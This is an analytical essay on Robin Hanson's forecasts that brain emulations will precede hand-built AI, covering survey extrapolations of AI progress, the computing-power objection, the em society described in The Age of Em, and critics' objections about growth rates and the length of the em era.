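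Hanson's explanation, drawn from psychology, was that people thinking about something distant and abstract tend to rely on a simple theory and forget the messy details. He compared this to being sure you will have a happy marriage one day while having doubts about next week with your actual partner. A researcher who has worked on one problem for twenty years knows which obstacles remain, so Hanson thought asking about past progress gave a better basis for a forecast. He added that past experience is relevant only while the field has similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

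The same 2016 survey allows a test of this explanation, because its organizers included Hanson's question, crediting him with the approach. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents named the area they had worked in longest and estimated what share of the distance to "roughly human level abilities" at its tasks the area had covered since they joined it. The median extrapolation was 36 years from 2020. The median answer to the direct question, in the version that asked for the year with a 50% chance, was 40 years from 2016. Both give 2056, so thinking about their own area did not make these researchers more pessimistic.

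### Does experience explain the gap?

Hanson had an answer to this too. In an email to AI Impacts in February 2020, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested filtering the other survey in the same way. Half of the 2016 respondents had been in the field for six years or less. The filter made a large difference:

| Who answered | Usable answers | Median time left from 2020 | Implied year |
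|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | about 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

Hanson was therefore right that experience affects this measure a lot. But 142 years is still far short of 372, and the 142-year figure is based on eight people.

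It is also unclear whether the experienced researchers know something the others don't. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen themselves, or that most of the progress may be recent, so people with long careers are averaging it with many slow years. In the second case, the newcomers' estimates are the better guide as long as the faster pace continues.

Another possible explanation is that people give much the same modest percentage however long they have worked in an area, so the formula produces later dates for those with longer careers. An answer of 12% implies 143 years from 2020 if the person has twenty years' experience, but 25 years if they have four. Both figures are close to the medians in the table.

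Direct forecasts show no such pattern. Grace and colleagues found that neither a researcher's seniority nor their citation count predicted when they expected human-level AI. If experience revealed obstacles that beginners had missed, one might expect it to affect these forecasts too. Hanson could reply that the direct question leads everyone, experienced or not, to think abstractly.

### A constant rate

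The extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its average past speed, but many of the people who supplied the numbers did not believe that speed was constant. In the 2016 survey, 67% said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 10% said the first half had been faster. The survey is much better evidence than Hanson's nine replies because it received 111 answers to the question about distance, although a six-year career is a short time to notice a trend.

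Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report an October 2023 survey that asked the question again. The median extrapolation was 19 years, down from 40 in 2016. At a constant rate of progress, it should have fallen only to 33 in those seven years, so the expected date moved about fourteen years earlier. Some of that shift may come from a change in the sample, since the later survey covered six publication venues instead of two and respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years instead of six. The share who reported acceleration, 60%, was about the same as before.

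### Which subfields count?

Estimating a date for human-level AI from progress in separate subfields requires an assumption about how many of them must reach human level. AI Impacts used the median subfield. Hanson thought the date would be later, because a broadly capable machine probably needs human-level ability in most subfields, not just half.

*AGI Timelines*, a 2016 post by Peter McCluskey on the blog Bayesian Investor, distinguishes two meanings of "subfield". Some subfields are sets of tasks, such as vision or language. A machine with general abilities needs all of these, so the median is a reasonable choice and the slowest areas may matter even more. Other subfields are rival methods. If one method works very well, it makes the others obsolete, and their slow progress no longer matters. McCluskey's example is genetic algorithms, which already looked obsolete next to neural networks.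 Hanson's list contains both kinds, but McCluskey noted that they gave fairly similar results, which is a point in Hanson's favour.

Hanson insisted on using areas as researchers had defined them twenty years earlier. Otherwise, he argued, people would look back, pick out whatever had gone well and call it a field. This is a sensible precaution against hindsight, but it leaves out new approaches that did not yet have a name and keeps the dead ends. McCluskey expected many of the old subfields to be dead ends because AI had been so immature.

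The 2016 survey had the opposite problem. It went only to machine learning researchers, leaving out those who work on reasoning by analogy or knowledge representation, so it may have missed slow areas that a human-level machine will need. Oddly, people who named machine learning as a whole implied 32 years to human level, while those who named a narrower area implied 44. The narrower areas should have the earlier dates, because if the whole field has reached human level, its parts should have too.

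Hanson's choice of whom to ask raises similar doubts. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside properly conducted surveys in favour of an informal one that suited his view. McCluskey thought both kinds of evidence were worth having, but said Hanson played down how much his experts disagreed, including about whether progress was speeding up.

### What "5% of the way" means

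Nobody has a unit for measuring how far a program is from human-level ability. For example, a quarter of the video program's sentences were true, but few people would say that it had come a quarter of the way to describing videos as humans do. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. AI Impacts found this hard to turn into a percentage, although it may be the change that matters most to users.

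A percentage makes most sense if intelligence is, as Hanson thinks, a large collection of tools, each with a limited job. Researchers could then count roughly how many they had found and how many were missing. If Yudkowsky was right that a few deep insights are missing, a field might stay at 5% for decades and then make most of the remaining progress at once. Because the estimate relies on Hanson's view of intelligence, it can't be used as independent evidence for that view.

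### The growth of computing power

In July 2021 Mark Xu and Carl Shulman published an argument that linear extrapolation leads to absurd conclusions. Researchers made their 5% of progress during twenty years in which the computing power available to them grew about a thousandfold. To assume that the same rate continues is to assume that this growth continues too. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarized the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, gives the simplest version of the sum. Over 372 years, computing power would increase by a factor of

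1000^(372/20) ≈ 10^56

Xu and Shulman made a more careful calculation. They assumed that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year, which multiplies the money available by about 10^5. They also assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 7.7 years, which contributes another factor of 10^48. Together these multiply the available computing by 10^53. As Shah points out, this is vastly more computing than it took for human beings to evolve. It is even more than ordinary computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Since evolution produced intelligence with less, Xu and Shulman concluded that something must be wrong with the extrapolation.

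They suggested that people's sense of progress lags behind the growth of resources and catches up near the end. Suppose you invest one dollar at 10% a year and want ten billion. After 217 years you have one billion and feel a tenth of the way there. If you extrapolate linearly, you expect to need more than 2,100 years in total, but you reach your goal in another 24. Natural history may have followed a similar pattern. Most people would probably say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was much less than 90% of the way to human level, yet more than 99% of the history of life had passed by the time chimpanzees appeared.

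Shah mentions, but mostly rejects, the objection that computing power may not be what limits AI. If people would not know how to build a human-level AI even with unlimited computing power, then the power of computers in 2392 is irrelevant to the forecast. But this objection is hard for Hanson to use, because in his case against an intelligence explosion he argued that better algorithms had largely depended on better hardware, since the two had improved at similar rates. McCluskey gave this claim less than a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, computing power drives much of AI progress, and the objection does not weaken Xu and Shulman's argument.

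Hanson could also say that progress depends on how many times resources double, not on how many years go by. He used the estimate this way when he calculated how long the em era would last. Responses to the 2016 survey gave this idea some support. The median guess was that there would have been 50% less progress if hardware prices had fallen only fivefold in the past decade, instead of twentyfold. A fivefold fall is about half as many halvings as a twentyfold one. Respondents also thought that half the research effort would have meant 30% less progress.

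On that reading, the estimate no longer implies a particular date, because resources need not grow at their old rate. For several years before Xu and Shulman wrote, the computing power used for the largest AI models had been growing about tenfold a year. Three years at that pace equal twenty years at the older rate. That pace could not last long, because the cost would soon exceed the size of the economy, but even a short burst shortens the forecast by decades. Hanson's version also requires 10^53 times as much computing power before machines reach human level, so the comparison with evolution still applies to it.

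### From a date to an order

Even an accurate average of two centuries would not show that ems come first. It also matters how evenly progress arrives, which Hanson called its "lumpiness". Suppose that ems will take a century. If AI depends on a single discovery that could happen at any time, with a chance of 1 in 200 each year, the probability that it comes before the ems is

1 − (199/200)^100 ≈ 39%

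If AI instead depends on thousands of small advances, the lucky and unlucky years mostly cancel out. Hanson suggested that AI might then take 10% more or less time than expected. If AI took 180 to 220 years, ems arriving after a century would almost certainly come first.

Hanson argued in the 2019 interview that progress comes mostly from small advances. Studies of innovation find many small improvements and a few big ones. His most concrete measure was citations to research papers, which follow much the same distribution in every academic field, with the most cited papers accounting for a fairly small part of the total. He granted that AlphaGo, a program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players, was a large advance, but saw it as in line with the large advances of the previous seventy years.

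This is a reasonable argument against a sudden surprise when AI is known to be far away, but a much weaker one against the danger that the average itself is wrong. The same formula gives 372 years for Hanson's acquaintances and 36 for the larger survey. If the smaller figure is right, steady progress will almost certainly produce hand-built AI before an em that is a century away. McCluskey, who mostly agreed with Hanson's arguments against an intelligence explosion, gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of hand-built AI.

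## 2016: The society forecast in The Age of Em

Oxford University Press published *The Age of Em* in June 2016. One of the book's assumptions is based on Hanson's estimate of AI progress. At the pace he had estimated, hand-built AI would get 25–50% of the way to human level in a century, so he assumed that it would be less than halfway there when ems arrived. Employers would then want ems for a substantial period, because no other machine could do the same work. The book describes life in that period.

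### Assumptions and confidence

People who discuss ems usually ask whether they are possible, whether they would be conscious, or whether a copy would be the same person as the original. Hanson left these questions alone and asked what their society would be like. He took ems as given and went through physics, engineering, economics, sociology and psychology, applying the basic results that most specialists accept. When a question in one field got too complicated, he moved on to the next field. He also made some simplifying assumptions:

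- Ems are cheap to run, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy one exactly.
- Ems are opaque. Their owners can switch them on or off, copy them, erase them and change their speed, but can't redesign them beyond a few small tweaks. Nobody can give one person's gift for music to another.
- Markets are competitive, governments regulate little, and nobody is in charge.
- Everyone has had time to get used to the new world, because people behave less predictably during a transition.
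- Habits that nobody fully understands will continue. People swear, for example, so ems will too.

Ems are opaque, so they stay similar to humans, and Hanson can apply what we know about humans to them. As in 1994, he takes weak regulation as his baseline. He compared this choice to looking for lost keys under a lamppost, since economists predict best with supply and demand.

In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, the writer Andy Fitch noted that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. A forecast with such low odds can still be mostly right. If a book makes thirty independent guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all thirty are right is 0.8^30, or about one in 800, but a reader can still expect 24 of them to be right.

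Hanson told Fitch that he almost never combines several uncertain details to reach a further conclusion, so readers can reject most of the details and keep the rest. This is true of the detail about swearing but less true of the main results, because his estimate of how fast ems run depends on how fast the economy grows, and the size of em cities depends on that speed.

A revised paperback followed in June 2018, with 18% more text, 42% more citations and four new sections. Hanson's blog post *Age of Em Paperback* lists additions on slavery and foom, among other topics. He still declined to say whether he loved or hated the em world, because critics could then accuse him of bending the analysis to suit his values.

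### Fast and slow minds

A brain emulation, or em, does many calculations in parallel, so it runs faster on more processors. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson estimated that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. At higher speeds, he expected cost to rise faster than speed.

Suppose an em runs at s times human speed, and that an em at human speed costs c an hour. Over t hours of clock time,

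subjective time = s·t, cost = c·s·t

so each subjective hour costs c at any speed. An employer pays the same for an hour of an em engineer's thought whether it takes an hour or 3.6 seconds, and can choose whatever speed suits the job.

Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so she experiences 2.7 years in one clock day and 83 years in one clock month. If she works a 12-hour day, as he thought ems might, she finishes it in 43 seconds of clock time.

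An em who steers a supertanker can think slowly, but one who controls a small, quick machine has to think fast. Ems who deal with humans would run at human speed. Two teams racing to finish a program might run near the maximum speed, spend a fortune and be done almost at once. Resting at high speed also makes sense. An em who works at human speed could take a day off at a thousand times that speed and be back at work in under a minute and a half.

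Managers would run fast too. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk from before the book, Hanson (2012) described a firm of 341 people in which every four people share a boss, every four bosses share a boss, and so on to the top. The top three levels contain 21 managers (16 + 4 + 1), who spend most of their time in meetings. One em running 21 times faster could do all their jobs, with no need for meetings among them. Her subordinates would speed up briefly whenever they had to talk to her. Hanson concluded that em firms would be better coordinated than ours, and therefore larger.

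He thought about a fifth of jobs would require a physical body and the rest would take place at virtual desks. Human reaction time, about a tenth of a second, roughly matches how fast people can move their limbs. An em who thinks 16 times faster would therefore feel comfortable in a body 16 times shorter, and a typical em's natural body would be two millimetres tall.

Ems who work or socialize together need similar speeds, so Hanson expected speeds to cluster, with each group about eight times faster than the one below it. The groups would become social classes. Faster ems would be richer, hear the news first and tend to win arguments. A slow em could speed up to visit a faster culture and bring back its music, but by the time her friends had heard it, the faster culture would be listening to something else.

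Hanson settled on a thousand times human speed as a compromise. If an em runs too slowly, her job changes before her career is over. Suppose a career lasts a subjective century and the economy doubles every month. At a hundred times human speed, the career takes a year of clock time, in which the economy grows about 4,000-fold. At a thousand times, it takes five weeks, and the economy slightly more than doubles. But an em who runs much faster than that can't easily meet anyone who isn't close by. In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson put the typical speed within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed. He thought it might slowly fall during the em era, as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them.

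### A few dense cities

Ems can meet in a virtual room while their hardware stays where it is, but the signals between them take time. Humans don't notice a delay shorter than their reaction time of about a tenth of a second. For an em who runs s times faster, the limit is s times shorter. Light travels 300,000 km a second and has to go there and back, so the greatest distance for a natural conversation is roughly

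d = (300,000 × 0.1) / 2s = 15,000/s kilometres

This closely matches the distances that Hanson gave in the book and in the 2012 talk.

| Speed compared with a human | Greatest distance for a natural meeting | Clock time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about the size of the Earth | 1 year |
| 16 | 1,000 km | 23 days |
| 256 | 60 km | 34 hours |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 9 hours |
| 16 million | 1 metre | 2 seconds |

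Signals in optical cable travel about a third slower than light in empty space, which would reduce the typical em's limit to around 10 km. She could still talk naturally with people across much of a large city, but not with people in the next city.

Congestion limits the size of today's cities. Hanson wrote in a short paper, *Brain emulation economies* (2015), that when a city's population doubles, each inhabitant becomes about 10% more productive, but congestion costs per person rise by 34%. Ems who meet virtually would add hardly any traffic, so their cities could grow much larger before congestion outweighed the gains. Hanson expected most ems to live in a handful of huge cities, or perhaps just one, and thought that nations and cities would merge.

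He also noticed a pattern in the size of communities. Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50, most farmers in villages of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in urban areas of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, and squaring once more gives a trillion. Hanson calls the pattern mysterious, and three data points without an explanation add little to the argument about congestion.

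The heat from so much hardware in one place could limit how dense a city could be, so Hanson proposes cooling the hardware with pipes that branch into smaller and smaller ones. Pipes for cooling and transport would fill about half the volume of an em city. The cooling pipes would bring in icy water and carry it away close to boiling. Ems would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson therefore expected em cities to be near coasts and towards the poles, with the first perhaps in Norway.

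Space in the centre would be expensive, so the buildings there would be tall and packed with dense hardware, and many of the ems in them would be fast. The heat and chemicals might kill a human visitor. The ems would see none of this unless they chose to, because they would spend their time in beautiful virtual surroundings, which would cost very little to provide.

### Work done by copies

Today the best contract lawyer in a city can take only a few clients, and everyone else has to hire someone worse. If firms can copy her, they can all hire a copy. Hanson expected most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, though in talks he has usually said a few hundred, so the figure is a rough guess. He compared the em labour market with ordinary industries, where about a dozen producers typically supply most of what people buy because buyers want only limited variety.

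Compared with today's humans, the typical em would be about as exceptional as an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state. She would still be poor, for the reason Hanson gave in 1994. He expected competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time technicians had scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful tweaks. Some ems might let anyone copy them for free. An employer would then pay for another em only what her advantage over the free ones was worth.

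When a questioner asked whether ems might be property, Hanson replied that most of the scenario would look the same either way. He also thought that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, since a slave would cost about as much to keep as a worker would cost to hire. Because the first scans would probably destroy the brain, he thought scanning companies would need volunteers, who would have to expect to be free as ems.

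Investors would at first look for people at the peak of their careers in occupations with many customers, such as law and software engineering. But the em economy would soon need skills that no human has, and people of fifty find it hard to start again. Hanson told Fitch that firms would then ask the parents of very promising young children for permission to scan the children destructively. He saw great potential for ethical conflict in this.

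Training would cost very little per worker, because a clan could pay for one excellent childhood and education and spread the cost over a million copies. Like Shulman's superorganisms, it could also keep only the best of several trainees. Clans would therefore want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary as little as possible. Most ems would be near their most productive age, between 50 and a few hundred subjective years.

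Copies made for one short task, which Hanson calls spurs, would do most of the work. An em splits off a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur finishes its task within hours, then ends or retires. An ordinary em needs hardware for all 24 hours of the day, so each hour of work takes two hours of running time if the em works 12 hours a day, and three if it works 8. A spur works for as long as it exists, which fits Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. However, the original learns nothing from the task.

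One of his examples is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past twenty years. Each day he splits into a thousand copies, each copy does a two-hour job, and only one of them carries on to the next day. If that one also has 14 waking hours of leisure each day, he remembers mostly leisure, but the copies together spend 2,000 of their 2,014 waking hours, or over 99%, on plumbing.

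As in 1994, Hanson expected most ems to see such an end as forgetting rather than death, though he did not argue that this view is philosophically correct.

Spurs would also let people judge a secret without learning it. Suppose a president wants to start a war but can't make the reasons public. The president and a skeptical citizen each put a copy into a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains the reasons. The citizen's copy sends out a single yes or no, and then both copies end. The citizen now knows whether the reasons would have persuaded her, but not what they are. The same method could help with auditing and counselling.

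It is hard to stay friends with someone who keeps forgetting your conversations. Hanson's solution was to copy whole teams, whose members would work together, mostly socialize with each other, and end or retire together. If a job needed more men than women, couples could still form. The partner in less demand would run slowly and speed up for their time together.

Ems who last longer than a day would still have limited careers. Hanson argued that minds, like old software, become harder to adapt as they accumulate experience, so after about a subjective century an em could no longer compete with younger copies. She could then retire rather than end, running at 1% of her working speed for 1% of the cost. If her savings grew as fast as an economy that doubles every month, she could afford this indefinitely after setting aside little more than one subjective year's running costs.

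He compared these retirees to ghosts, since they would be all around but know little about current affairs and have hardly any influence on them. Their lives would last as long as the em civilization did, but might not feel long, since an em slowed to a millionth of human speed would experience about one minute in two years.

### Clans, law and values

A clan might have millions of living members, all with the same character and the same memories up to the point where they split. Hanson expected ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families. Clans would finance their members, negotiate their wages and buy shares in the firms where they work. They could also use the experience of many similar copies to advise a member on her career or marriage. With so few clans, everyone would know the main ones, so an em who met a stranger from one of them would already know what its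 members are like, much as foragers know everyone in their band.

If a spur commits a crime and then ends, nobody is left to punish. Hanson's answer was to make the clan liable, which would give it a reason to police its own members. Courts could learn what a suspect knew and intended from a copy the suspect had archived just before the crime. A police spur could search private files, report only whether it had found a crime, and then end. Ems would especially fear mind theft, because a thief could torture or interrogate a stolen copy, or put it to work in competition with the original.

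Elections would need new rules too. With one vote per em, a clan could win by running vast numbers of very slow, cheap copies. Hanson suggested weighting votes by speed. Since the cost of an em is proportional to its speed, this would come close to allocating votes in proportion to spending on hardware.

Wages would be more equal than ours, because nearly everyone would earn little more than it costs to exist. Wealth would probably be less equal, because rich humans die and their heirs seldom do as well, while an em could accumulate wealth indefinitely. In his 2012 talk, Hanson projected that the richest individual's share of the world's wealth would rise from 0.02% to 3%. Ems would also differ far more than we do in how fast they think and how long they live.

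Hanson based his forecast of em values on a theory of how human values have changed. Farming required people to accept hierarchy, property, war and tedious work, which foragers would have found unnatural. Hanson argued that farming societies used religion and strong pressure to conform to make people accept these things. In the last few centuries, many people have become rich enough to ignore that pressure and have drifted back towards forager attitudes, which he roughly equates with liberal ones. He calls this rich and unusual time a "dreamtime" that probably can't last. Ems would be poor, as farmers were, so he expected them to be more religious, more respectful of authority and less democratic than we are, though still relaxed about sex.

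Hanson conceded that the theory was questionable but thought it plausible enough. He also argued, independently of the theory, that productive people today are more likely than others to be married, religious and conscientious, so firms that scan the most productive people would get more ems with these traits. This is reasonable as a weak prediction, but the thousand best workers are the ones who would matter, and a tendency among workers in general may not hold among them.

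### An economy that doubles every month

In the book, growth comes mainly from a source Hanson had named in 2008, the ability of factories to make workers faster than parents and schools can. A worker with a thousand machines is not much more productive than one with five hundred, so today growth has to come mostly from better machines. If em factories double both workers and machines, output roughly doubles, and the factories can then repeat the process.

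In *Brain emulation economies*, Hanson compared this with the limits on earlier societies. Foragers found it hard to get more food, and farmers ran short of good land. Ems would eventually run out of raw materials and space on Earth, but he thought they could grow enormously first.

The book's summary says the economy would double in about a month, or even less, and Hanson has also put the doubling time at a few weeks. He based the estimate on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and on his extrapolation from past growth modes. The factory estimate is the better evidence, because the extrapolation's result depends heavily on the choice of curve. But the whole economy can double that fast only if mines, power stations and cooling systems multiply as quickly as the factories do.

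Stronger competition and the greater importance of computers would also speed up growth. Hanson did not think fast minds would help much, although many people assume they would. This makes sense if every subjective hour costs the same, because a firm then gets no more thought for its money from one fast em than from a thousand slow ones. Innovation would continue, but most growth would come from adding workers and equipment.

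For a typical em, the economy would double about every 83 subjective years, so her world would seem more stable than ours. But slow projects would be terrible investments. A spacecraft that took a year to reach Mars would tie up money that could have grown 4,000-fold, so Hanson expected ems to stay on Earth. He thought this era might last only a year or two of clock time.

### Ordinary humans

In Hanson's forecast, humans could no longer earn a living. He told MIT IDE that if ems were much better than humans at any jobs, they would probably be better at almost all of them, so all humans would have to retire at about the same time.

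As in the 1994 article, the gains would go to people with assets. Humans would begin the era owning the land, shares and patents from which the em economy grew. Their share of the world's wealth would fall as ems acquired more of it, but the value of what humans owned would rise very fast.

An invented example shows how much a little capital would matter. Suppose your investments double every month and you pay your expenses, E, at the end of it. Wealth of W becomes

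2W − E

If you spend $2,000 a month and start with $3,000, you have $4,000 after one month, $6,000 after two, and over $4 million after a year. If you start with $1,500, you have $1,000 after one month and nothing after two. Your savings grow only if you start with more than one month's expenses. The example assumes that your investments grow as fast as the economy and that rapid growth begins before your savings run out, but wages might well fall before that growth begins.

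Many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson said they would starve unless they had insurance, or some arrangement for sharing the wealth, before ems arrived. He expected that some societies would make such arrangements and others would not, as in the past. He thought the change could take as little as five years once it began, so waiting for clear signs would be unwise.

Owning capital is of little use to humans if ems can take it. Hanson compared humans with today's retirees. Workers could kill retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because they are fond of some retirees and partly because it would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Hanson saw a weakness in the comparison, because workers expect to retire one day, while ems would not expect to become human. But many ems would expect to become slow retirees, who would be nearly as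 defenceless as humans and would depend on the same property rights.

The argument works best if humans and ems use the same courts, banks and markets, because ems could abolish separate human institutions with little harm to themselves. Hanson therefore recommended integrating human and em institutions. He also wanted the transition to go smoothly, because ems who succeeded despite human opposition might resent humans instead of feeling grateful to them. Humans would also need the em civilization to remain stable, since a collapse or major revolution could kill them along with the retired ems.

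Humans would have little time to respond to any of this, because a typical em would live through years while humans lived through days. Hanson therefore expected human life to look much as it did before, apart from changes in prices and many new products. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he called human survival through the em era "a reasonable hope", which he said was quite different from telling people not to worry. He could say little about what would happen to humans afterwards.

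## 2016 to 2018: Objections to the book and the length of the em era

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson divided his critics into a majority who found the book too weird and mostly kept quiet, and a minority who found it not weird enough and wrote reviews. Most often, these reviewers accepted that ems would come first but objected that fast em researchers would then build AI within a few hours, leaving no em era worth studying.

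### Ten doublings

Hanson answered in a 2016 blog post by measuring the remaining work on hand-built AI in doublings of the economy instead of years. He argued that the economy grows mainly through innovation, so it doubles only when people have roughly doubled their abilities across all its sectors. If AI research keeps its usual pace relative to other fields, it advances by the same amount in each doubling, however long the doubling takes.

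Hanson assumed that AI would take three centuries at past rates of progress. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries is 20 doublings. If ems arrive halfway, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months. He expected ems to run so fast that a career of a subjective century or more would fit into each doubling, which makes the era at least ten subjective centuries long. At exactly a thousand times human speed, it would last about 830 subjective years.

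His adjustments to this figure fit into one formula. Let w be the years of AI work left, at today's pace, when ems arrive. Let a be the factor by which ems speed up AI research relative to other innovation, and b the share of em growth that comes from innovation. The number of doublings left is

n = w / (15·a·b)

| Case | Doublings left | Clock time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
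| Hanson's main case, with 150 years of work left | 10 | 10 months | 830 years |
| Half of em growth comes from making more ems | 20 | 20 months | 1,670 years |
| Ems double the relative pace of AI research | 5 | 5 months | 420 years |
| Only 15 years of work left | 1 | 1 month | 83 years |
| Only 15 years left, and ems double the relative pace | 0.5 | 2 weeks | 42 years |

The result depends most on w. "Halfway" is cautious by Hanson's own numbers. If ems take one century and AI takes two to four, 100 to 300 years of work remain when ems arrive, or 7 to 20 doublings. But w comes from the same estimate of AI progress that supports the emulation-first premise. Machine learning researchers' answers to a 2016 survey implied human-level AI around 2056. If they are right, ems would have to arrive by 2041 to leave even one doubling.

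One doubling lasts as long as a single em career, which is hardly enough time for clans, laws and huge cities to develop. The time available may be even shorter in practice, because Hanson thought the change to an em economy might take five years, and ordinary AI researchers would do a third of the remaining 15 years' work in that time.

Hanson's colleague Caplan called the forecast that the em economy would double every month the book's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. He wrote that zoning laws alone could prevent such fast growth, and that there would be hundreds of other bottlenecks. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation would have a strong reason to remove the obstacles if doing so would let it dominate the world. Caplan replied that faster change meets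 more obstacles, and put the chance of monthly doubling, if ems were developed, at one in a million at most.

Caplan's argument is a serious objection to the society Hanson forecasts, because Hanson can answer it only with the factory estimate and a weak historical pattern. But the argument implies a longer em era. If the growth rate only doubled, the economy would double every 7.5 years, and ten doublings would take 75 years.

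### Could a million fast researchers finish the job?

Hanson also stated the objection about fast researchers in an extreme form. Until now, it runs, about a thousand average researchers have worked on AI at any one time. Ems could supply a million, each a hundred times better than average and running a million times faster than a human. Research effort would grow by a factor of

(10^6 × 10^2 × 10^6) / 10^3 = 10^11

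If progress grew in proportion, three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

He replied first that these researchers would be extremely expensive. An em at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much to run, so a million of them would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, or a billion typical ones. If the em economy starts with a million typical ems and doubles every month, it reaches a billion after ten months, and the project would then take up the entire economy. This is a good answer to the extreme version of the objection.

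Hanson also doubted the factor of a hundred for quality. Some researchers publish far more than others, but nobody can predict which ones will, and young copies of them might not do as well in another field.

He wrote that, where people have measured it, research progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it, so four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. This helps his case less than it might seem to, because the square root of 10^11 is still about 316,000, and at that rate the remaining 150 years of work would take a little over four hours.

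A smaller project could still finish 150 years of work in one month, which would require progress 1,800 times faster than today. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of effort, that takes 1,800², or about 3.2 million, times the present effort. Starting from a thousand researchers, this means 3.2 billion at human speed, or 3.2 million typical ems. That is 0.3% of the workforce in an economy of a billion typical ems. Nobody has measured returns over anything like this range, so the calculation shows only that square-root returns would not be enough to prevent a short em era.

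Hanson therefore needs his further claim that most useful innovation happens outside formal research, and that advances in different fields depend on each other. If so, AI could not get far ahead of the rest of the economy, however many researchers worked on it. As evidence, he pointed out that countries that spend more on research do not grow much faster, though he granted that studies vary and that there could be a modest effect. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander looked up the study the book cites for weak returns to research and found that it related crop productivity to government funding of agricultural research. Private research, he wrote, usually has a much larger effect. Alexander was defending an early date for AI, so his objection applies to the order of arrival as well as the length of the era.

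AI research may also be a special case. Hanson argued that fast ems would speed up every field that physical processes do not strongly limit, so AI research would speed up less than twice as much as the others. But he based his forecast that the economy would double every month largely on how fast factories can reproduce themselves. If factories limit economic growth, software research, which needs few of them, could outpace the economy by much more than a factor of two.

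Ems might also help AI researchers by letting them inspect and experiment on a working mind. Hanson doubted that this would double the pace of AI research, because he saw the brain as tangled code. On a mailing list, Rafal Smigrodzki replied that a few hundred electrodes can already bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord to move a limb, which suggests that the brain has separable parts. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, answered that one such case does not show that the brain is more modular than ordinary software. Even old statistical programs, which learn from data, would be hard to reconstruct without the original source code.

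McCluskey considered this the most doubtful part of the book. Hanson has to assume that human-level intelligence is so hard to understand that ems live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds AI from scratch, and that ems themselves resist redesign for a long time. McCluskey suggested that the second assumption could be partly wrong, since someone might emulate a bonobo and find that a few changes to its brain produce something cleverer than a human. He also complained that the book treats a quick route to superintelligent software as unlikely but does not say what to do about "modest probabilities of huge risks". The complaint is fair, because even on Hanson's figures Bostrom's second transition would come within a year or so of the first.

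### Would ems stay human?

Alexander liked the book and recommended it, but he disagreed with its premise and its picture of ems. He accused Hanson of a double standard in predicting whether ems or human-level AI would come first, for being so strict about surveys of AI researchers when, as far as Alexander could tell, he had not asked a single neuroscientist when brain emulation would be possible.

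Alexander's main objection to the forecast society was that Hanson's ems are too much like us. He asked readers to imagine a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with a business-running program. Its human shareholders are replaced by banks run by algorithms, which lend it money to increase their own value, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. Each step raises profits, but the resulting economy grows without serving anyone. Alexander called this the "Ascended Economy", an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, and thought the em world would be an early stage of it. In *Ascended Economy?*, he acknowledged that many readers had rightly questioned the idea.

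Alexander expected small changes to em brains to cause most of the damage. The book itself suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality to save time. Employers could also give ems the equivalent of a stimulant, applied only to the brain regions where it helps and without harming a body. They could control an em's reward centre directly, so that she never wanted to think about anything except her task. They could test each change on thousands of copies and reload any that went wrong. Alexander thought an em treated like this would not fall in love.

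In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander accepted nearly all the claims in the book's main area and disputed only how likely the scenario was and how valuable the resulting civilization would be. That understates the disagreement, because they also disagreed about whether ems would fall in love, which is a question about what em society would be like.

The rest of Hanson's reply is better. He argued that human habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it usually makes more sense to adapt them than remove them. He said that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities a focused one misses, and that people who attend only to their tasks lose out to colleagues who build relationships. His example was Alexander, who worked full time as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays. Hanson argued that many copies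 of Alexander, largely unchanged, would be in demand in an em economy.

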